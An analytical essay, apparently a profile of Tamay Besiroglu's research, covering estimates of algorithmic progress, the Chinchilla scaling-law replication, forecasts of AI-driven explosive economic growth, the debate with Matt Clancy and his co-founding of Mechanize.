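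Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, whereas the 2024 paper's rate would give about 380-fold. Much of what the 2024 paper counted as algorithmic progress may therefore have been better data, which its authors said they could not separate from better use of data.

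| Estimate | What it measures | Compute saving per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition, from 2012 | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 10 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores of the most capable models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Patel and Han | Easy benchmarks, small models, 2019 to 2025 | 1.9-fold | Not calculated |

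The two papers Besiroglu co-wrote hold up reasonably well as estimates for large models in the years they covered. The rates they estimated are a poor guide to small models and may be too slow for 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since early 2026. The fall alone doesn't show how much came from better algorithms and how much from more compute, but it makes a steady rate of improvement harder to assume.

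### Whether algorithms now matter more than compute

In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. The 2024 finding was that most progress came from scaling and that the share due to algorithms was shrinking. The two claims don't necessarily conflict, because Kaplan was describing later models, and capabilities include what a model learns through reinforcement learning.

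The share due to algorithms can also rise because compute is growing more slowly, even if algorithms are not improving any faster. If compute grows fourfold a year and better methods add another 2.7-fold, the methods account for about 42% of the combined growth, measured in logarithms. If compute stops growing, they account for all of it. Since most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, slower growth in training compute probably explains part of Kaplan's statement. Anthropic has not published the gain from each technique, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (自由時報, 2026), so outsiders cannot work out how large that part is.

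The 2025 estimates fall between the two. The most capable models gained about 0.55 points a year, and better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3, just over half. A 4.5-fold yearly increase in compute, close to the growth rate in training compute before 2026, would add the remaining 0.25. The share due to algorithms could be anywhere from a fifth to nine-tenths, but the 2024 paper's finding that algorithms were becoming less important does not seem to have held since.

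### Whether better algorithms need more compute

AI systems that took over AI research might find better algorithms, which would make them better researchers, and so on, without any new chips. In his April 2025 interview with Patel, Besiroglu doubted that automated research alone would cause such runaway progress, because he thought algorithmic discoveries themselves depend on growing compute, as in his example of the 2015 team that could not have built a reasoning model.

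His earlier papers offer some support. In 2022 Erdil and Besiroglu noted that an algorithm can be worse than its rival on small problems and better on large ones, so researchers with little compute may have no reason to prefer it. They cited an experiment by Andrej Karpathy in which a miniature transformer performed poorly with only as much compute as a 1989 image network. They also cited research on linear programming, a method for optimising schedules, supply chains and the like. Hardware became 20 times faster, while the algorithms improved 9-fold on one class of problems and 50-fold on another. One would expect similar rates if discoveries depended on hardware, though they could have other causes.

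The historical data are not enough to settle this. Ho and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that researchers had introduced new algorithms while scaling up compute, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The same pattern would appear if companies had bought more chips because the algorithms looked promising.

Later work has strengthened the case that scale matters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that switching to transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of network, saves more compute at larger scales. It concludes that limits on compute would make new efficiency gains harder to discover as well as harder to use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explores what this could mean for automated research. Economists usually treat capability as algorithm quality multiplied by compute, so a better algorithm always helps. In the paper's extreme alternative,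 better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them, so even a sudden leap in algorithms would not help until more chips were available.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that scale-dependence makes runaway progress less likely, but argues that the effect is probably small. In many models, progress runs away if r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs, is above 1. The concern about scale-dependence is that growing compute has inflated past efficiency gains, and therefore r. Davidson replies that companies probably measure those gains between one model and the next, when compute has not grown much.

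He illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 algorithms would take 10^26 FLOP, so the new algorithms appear to be about 3.3 times as efficient. If the company instead tests them at the 2025 scale, they are only 2.5 times as efficient. In logarithms, which is how growth rates combine, that is about a quarter less progress. An r of 2 would stay well above the threshold of 1, but an r of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9. Davidson's reply works best if r is comfortably above 1, and he asks AI companies to publish the measurements that would show whether it is.

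His calculation covers how much a new algorithm saves, but not how much compute researchers need to find it. The Claude models of 2026 are evidence on both points. They improved a great deal without ever-larger training runs, but Anthropic's total spending on compute kept growing fast. Besiroglu's argument therefore still stands if discoveries depend on all the compute available for research. 自由時報 reports that McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the algorithmic research, even without much larger training runs. A real test would require largely automated research with a nearly fixed supply of chips, which no company has tried.

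### Checking DeepMind's scaling law

Both algorithmic-progress papers drew on DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, and so did the forecasts of when training text would run out. DeepMind's team, led by Jordan Hoffmann, had trained more than 400 models to find the best balance between model size and data. They estimated it in three ways. Two methods supported about 20 tokens per parameter, while the third implied about 70. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to repeat the third, which fits the formula

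L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. A / N^α is the extra error from a limited number of parameters, and B / D^β is the extra error from limited data. The exponents α and β set how quickly each kind of error shrinks.

Besiroglu and his co-authors took their data from a chart in DeepMind's paper. They converted the PDF to a format that stores the exact position and colour of every dot. The position gave each model's size and training compute, which together determine the number of training tokens, and the colour gave the model's error to within about 0.01. This recovered 245 training runs. They left out five runs that used unusually little data for their model size, and checked that including them did not change the main conclusions.

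| Quantity | DeepMind's fit | New fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Best tokens per parameter, at Chinchilla's scale | About 70 | About 20 |

The difference in B is large but not statistically significant, because B is very uncertain. The differences in E and β are significant, and they matter in practice. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and about 1.4 trillion training tokens, or about 20 tokens per parameter. At 70 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a model with about 37 billion parameters on 2.6 trillion tokens.

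DeepMind's confidence intervals also looked too narrow. The best model size grows as compute raised to the power β / (α + β), and DeepMind gave this exponent a range of 0.454 to 0.455. The new 80% interval was about 50 times wider. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so an interval as narrow as DeepMind's would have required about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind probably had fewer than 500.

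After the first version of the replication came out, one of DeepMind's lead authors explained that the team had averaged the fitting errors across models instead of adding them up. This made the result so small that the fitting program stopped too early. The program also stopped too early when the team refitted resampled data to measure the uncertainty, so the estimates barely moved from their starting values and looked far more precise than they were.

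Besiroglu and colleagues also found a rounding problem. DeepMind's paper gave β as 0.28, but comments in its source files gave 0.2849. For a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens, rounding β down raises the predicted error from limited data by about 13%. Rounding caused most of the poor fit to the recovered data, and the early stop explains why the third method disagreed with the other two.

The correction supported DeepMind's practical advice, because all three methods now agreed on roughly the 20 tokens per parameter that Chinchilla had used. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later confirmed the original guidance under a range of changes to the analysis. But the new fit leaves the ratio uncertain for large models, allowing anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10^26 FLOP or more. A run of 10^26 FLOP could need anywhere from 8 trillion to 26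 trillion tokens, which adds uncertainty to any forecast of when text will run out.

This check is among the most convincing work in Besiroglu's record. The team found the error using only a published chart, and the original authors confirmed it. Such errors may be common. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that authors often omit details needed to repeat their work, and that small choices in the fitting can change the conclusions.

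Besiroglu's own estimates have some of the same weaknesses. The 2024 language paper's exponents, 0.068 for model size and 0.040 for data, are far below the 0.35 and 0.37 in the new Chinchilla fit. Ho and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that most of their models were small, in a range where the competing scaling laws have similar slopes. Their estimated halving time changed little when they tried other formulas, so it is more trustworthy than the underlying exponents.

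## Explosive growth and the move to Mechanize

Besiroglu's most far-reaching forecast is about what would happen to the economy if AI could do most human work. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu asked whether world economic growth would then become about ten times faster. They counted growth as explosive in any year when inflation-adjusted world output exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Because the comparison is with the previous peak, a quick recovery from a crash doesn't count.

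### Labour that money can buy

Erdil and Besiroglu argued that modern growth has stayed slow partly because investment can add machines but cannot quickly add people. They argued that AI able to replace workers would remove this limit. Part of each year's output could buy more AI workers, which would raise output further, and some of them would do research that made the others more productive.

Research makes growth accelerate because any number of workers can use the same idea at once. In a simple version of the model,

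Y = A × K^β

Y is output, A is productivity, and K is everything that money can buy, which would now include workers. If β is 1, doubling K doubles output. Erdil and Besiroglu added an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which implies that doubling research effort eventually raises A by about 25%. Output then grows 2.5-fold instead of twofold, which leaves more to invest in the next round. Growth keeps accelerating as long as β is above 0.68, which means that doubling K alone raises output by more than 60%.

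Growth could also become explosive without any new ideas, if AI workers were cheap enough. For this case the authors used

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Here A stays fixed, L is the number of workers, human or AI, and K is all other capital. If investors divide their money between AI workers and other capital in the best proportion, yearly growth settles at

g = 1262 × s / c^0.7

where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests, and c is the cost in dollars of an AI worker as productive as the average American. The constant comes from US output, employment and capital in 2019. Erdil and Besiroglu put c at about $15,000, using the price of Nvidia's H100 chip and an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second. With a saving rate of 20%, growth is then 30% a year.

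The result depends heavily on that estimate of the brain. If the true figure is ten times higher, an AI worker costs $150,000 and growth is only 6%. The authors expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, which would make up the difference in about a decade. But they left out the cost of robots, and an industrial welding robot alone cost around $100,000. They also ignored depreciation in the main calculation, although they assumed a chip lasts three years. If 30% of the stock wore out each year, the economy would need to save 40% of its output, a rate they noted some East Asian countries have reached.

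Their third argument was that automation could cause a large one-off jump in output even if people still had to do some of the work. If AI labour on the automated tasks is practically unlimited, output rises by a factor of

f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

where f is the share of tasks that only people can do. The number ρ is negative, and it is lower when tasks depend more on one another. With f at 10% and ρ at −1, output rises 100-fold. With f at 25% and ρ at −2, it rises only eightfold. Growth of 30% a year would produce the larger jump in about 18 years and the smaller one in eight, so a slower transition would not be explosive. The authors considered this their weakest argument. One reason was that all the computing hardware of the time could have run at most about 100 million simulated workers, which is far from unlimited labour.

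### What could prevent it

Erdil and Besiroglu assessed nine objections. They gave each of five a 10% to 33% chance of blocking explosive growth: regulation, scarce inputs such as land and energy, slow automation, the difficulty of making AI do what its users intend, and errors in official statistics. They gave each of the other four a 1% to 10% chance: research may be harder than expected, people may prefer goods made by people, earlier technologies did not speed up growth, and physical laws limit production.

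They argued that AI would be so valuable that governments would struggle to keep it restricted for decades. During the Industrial Revolution, Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out and Parliament eventually lifted the bans. Restrictions on AI might work for a time, because very large training runs are easy to notice, but enforcement would need increasing surveillance as training became cheaper. They compared this to nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it.

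Land and energy must limit growth eventually, but the authors thought output could rise about 100-fold first. People use roughly a thousandth of the solar energy reaching the Earth, by one of the paper's estimates, and have built on about 1.5% of its habitable land. Explosive growth could therefore happen before these limits applied, if full automation took 20 years or less.

Slow automation is a more serious problem. If physical work proves much harder to automate than office work, the gains could be spread over so many decades that no single year is exceptional. A 10,000-fold rise in output over 80 years is only about 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu replied that even a very large gap in difficulty would probably take no more than 30 to 40 years to cross. They added that the last tasks to be automated would bring the largest gains, because each had been holding back all the rest. That is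 a good reason to expect growth to speed up late in the process, but only if AI eventually takes over those tasks.

If the five larger objections each had a 20% chance of preventing explosive growth, the four smaller ones each had a 5% chance, and all nine were independent, the chance of explosive growth would be only about 27%. The authors thought the risks were closely linked, since AI capable enough to overcome one bottleneck would probably overcome others. They concluded that if human-level AI arrived this century, explosive growth this century was "about as likely as not", which they defined as a 33% to 66% chance. They also called anything below 20% unreasonably low. Much of the difference between 27% and their conclusion therefore comes from their judgement that the risks are closely linked, for which they had little data.

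### The debate with Matt Clancy

Besiroglu gave more exact numbers in a June 2023 debate with Matt Clancy, an economist at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the growth paper. The debate, *The Great Inflection*, defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, lasting at least ten years. Clancy took this to mean about 20% a year per person, enough to make people six times richer in a decade. Ten years at 20% would meet this definition but not the growth paper's, while a single year at 35% would meet only the paper's.

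Besiroglu put the chance of human-level AI this century at about 80%, and the chance of explosive growth if AI automates most tasks at 65%. Multiplying the two gives about 52%, close to the even odds in the paper's introduction. Clancy put the second probability at 10% to 20%.

Clancy began with a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which every invention requires many different tasks, all of them essential. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year and the people who did them move to the remaining tasks, those tasks have 1% more workers. But if inventions also get 1% harder each year, the two effects cancel out and growth stays at 2%. Clancy thought this matched the twentieth century, when machines replaced dockworkers, assembly workers and human calculators but growth did not visibly accelerate. Growth becomes explosive in this model only if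 automation speeds up greatly or covers every task.

Besiroglu agreed that one of these was probably necessary, and expected both. Earlier machines each did one narrow job, and engineers had to redesign factories around them. A general AI system could take over many tasks at once, and companies could improve it by buying more compute. He said that the compute used to train AI had doubled every six months for a decade and grown about 100-million-fold. Doubling at that pace for ten years gives only a million-fold increase, so the two figures don't match, but either is far faster than any workforce has grown.

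Clancy doubted explosive growth mainly because of what he called "a billion little bottlenecks". Robots may be hard to build, some jobs leave no data to learn from, crops and clinical trials take time, and many professions require a licence. People may also want human performers, teachers and judges. He didn't think any one of these would stop explosive growth, but expected them to add up. Industries without bottlenecks might advance very quickly, but their products would become cheap and make up a shrinking share of the economy.

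Besiroglu answered the point about time in most detail. He argued that a much richer economy could launch dozens of rocket designs at once, instead of launching one, watching it fail and trying again a year later. It could also replace some experiments with simulations. Clancy called many of these replies speculative and said that economic models were poor guides to conditions so far outside experience. Besiroglu partly accepted this. He ended by saying that a probability between 25% and 75% was reasonable, a much less definite position than his opening 65%.

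He also forecast that most hobbyists would be able to afford the largest training runs of 2023 within ten years, because the cost of training a given model was falling by about 60% a year. At that rate, the estimated $78 million cost of training GPT-4 would fall to about $8,000 in a decade. The forecast can be checked in 2033.

### GATE, and growth by late 2026

In March 2025 Epoch AI turned these ideas into a simulation, described in *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025). Erdil started the project and developed many of its main ideas. Besiroglu coordinated it and helped with the writing, so he deserves some credit but was not its main designer.

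In the simulation, investment buys chips and better algorithms, which let AI do more kinds of tasks and supply more "digital workers" for each task. This raises output, which pays for more investment. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest so that people can consume as much as possible over time. Tasks depend on one another, so work that still needs people holds back the rest. By default, though, displaced workers move to new tasks immediately, which makes these bottlenecks weaker than they would be in reality.

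Potlogea and Ho (2025) described the results for Epoch AI in *AI and explosive growth redux*, after Besiroglu had left. Growth could exceed 20% a year once AI had automated only 30% of tasks, and passed 30% once AI had automated somewhere between 50% and 70% of them. They then added to the simulation investor uncertainty, research benefits that the investing companies could not capture, and workers who could never change jobs. It still gave 12% growth when AI had automated 40% of tasks.

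Its default settings also gave 23% growth in 2027 and an ideal AI investment of $25 trillion in 2025, about 50 times the size of OpenAI's planned Stargate data centre project. Potlogea and Ho called the growth figure extremely unlikely and said they had built the model for general insight, not precise prediction. Scoring 23% as a forecast would be unfair, but a model whose developers reject its default results is weak evidence for the thesis, even if it shows that explosive growth follows from many combinations of standard assumptions.

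US economic growth was still far from explosive in late 2026, but this doesn't refute Besiroglu's forecast, which depends on AI that can replace people in most or all of their work, including physical work. No such system existed in December 2026. Clancy would also have expected ordinary growth at this stage, so growth so far does little to settle their disagreement.

### From studying automation to selling it

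Besiroglu told Patel that he helped start Epoch AI because he was unhappy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where bureaucracy made it hard to hire people and his supervisor had little interest in work that was difficult to publish. He and Jaime Sevilla wanted "much more grounded discussions of the future of AI", and he was frustrated by the poor arguments he saw online.

Mechanize has a very different purpose. When they announced the company on 17 April 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) said they wanted to bring about full automation of the economy "as soon as possible". They planned to build simulated workplaces for training models by reinforcement learning, along with tests of how well models perform. The weaknesses they hoped to fix, such as trouble with long tasks, were largely the ones that led Besiroglu to estimate that a drop-in remote worker would arrive in about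 2040. His forecast will be too late if the company succeeds quickly.

The founders described the possible market as "absurdly large", citing wages of about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. Total wages roughly measure what replacing all labour might be worth, but they are a poor guide to what a supplier of training environments could earn. AI labs, chip makers and employers would compete for the same money, and much of the gain would probably reach customers as lower prices.

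The growth thesis hardly changed. Barnett and his co-founders wrote that explosive growth was "likely" to result from completely automating labour. On the scale in the 2023 paper, "likely" means at least 66%, slightly above that paper's own estimate. But the announcement was not a calibrated forecast, and it assumed complete automation, a stronger condition than the paper's "most or all tasks". In the interview with Patel, Besiroglu said the company was aiming at ordinary jobs because he thought the world economy was not held back by a lack of good reasoning. He compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. He thought faster growth would also need better supply chains, more capital and improvements across many industries. This is close to Clancy's view of bottlenecks, except that Besiroglu expected broad automation to remove them.

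His public emphasis on the risks changed much more. In the 2023 debate he said that human labour might lose "most, if not almost all, of its value" and that AI could undermine democracy. He said governments could automate the suppression of protests, and owners could put data centres far from cities, out of reach of angry workers. The people who profited from AI might then shape the rules. He called this prospect very unfortunate. That same year he and Erdil wrote that regulations slowing AI "may well be prudent".

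By April 2025 he was stressing the benefits. He told Patel that wages could stay very high "for a while at least", and that many Americans would gain because they own homes or have retirement savings in shares. For this reason he thought public support for automation could be deep. He still expected political change but no longer presented it as a misfortune. He suggested that countries might copy places such as the United Arab Emirates, whose norms might suit AI better without being "classical liberal norms".

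The two statements about wages can both be true, because they describe different stages. As long as some tasks still need people, those tasks become more valuable and wages for them can rise. Once AI can do everything, no employer has a reason to pay a person more than an AI system costs for the same work. Full automation is Mechanize's stated goal, so the company is trying to shorten the period in which Besiroglu expected high wages. After full automation, people would depend on what they own or on what governments give them, and many people own very little.

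Besiroglu also gained a financial interest in faster automation when he moved to Mechanize, because sales of its product depend on it. Welcome to the Jungle, a jobs site, lists him as the company's co-founder and chief executive. He had no such product at Epoch AI, a non-profit. His financial interest is a reason to check his later arguments more carefully, especially those about public benefit, though it doesn't make them wrong.

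### Reception and later record

The launch drew strong criticism. TechCrunch's *Famed AI researcher launches controversial startup to replace all human workers everywhere* (2025) reported that people on X attacked the company's mission and said it might damage Epoch AI's reputation. One of the institute's directors replied sarcastically that a "comms crisis" was just what they had wanted for their birthday. Dyos (2025) covered the backlash for Fortune in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*.

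The worry about Epoch AI's reputation is understandable, because readers had treated its work as neutral research, and three former staff members were now using what they had learned there to speed up automation. Their move to Mechanize doesn't show that Epoch AI's earlier estimates were biased. Anyone can check its published data and methods, and some of its findings, such as the limits on power and training data, made rapid progress look harder.

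The founders' main defence in the announcement was that full automation could bring much higher living standards and goods that nobody can yet imagine. They mentioned no risks and did not explain how people without capital would share in the gains. Besiroglu's comments about homes and retirement accounts only partly answer that question, since they apply to Americans who already own assets.

The company's next work was much narrower than its mission. Mechanize says on its website that it sells training environments to leading AI labs and currently focuses on automating software engineering. In these environments, models build features, reorganise code and fix bugs. The company doesn't train models itself. Software is a sensible place to begin because a computer can check much of the work. But the founders had also promised to simulate coordinating with others, handling interruptions and doing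 long tasks that have no clear measures of success. Erdil had criticised METR's tests for being too tidy to represent real work, and training environments with automatic grading can have the same problem.

Investors still valued Mechanize highly. It raised $9.1 million at a $500 million valuation in a round announced in April 2026, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*, which also says the company had 30 to 50 employees. New investors bought less than 2% of the company. The same page summarises an argument by Mechanize's chief technology officer that people remain valuable because they are good at routine tasks and at adapting to disruptions, and that this limits how much AI can do alone. That fits the founders' long-held view that ordinary work is harder to automate than it looks.

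The valuation reflects what investors hoped the company would earn, so it is poor evidence of how much Mechanize has sped up automation. AI became much better at programming during 2025 and 2026, but the labs had many sources of training data and did the training themselves. To measure Mechanize's contribution, a lab would have to compare models trained with and without the company's environments.
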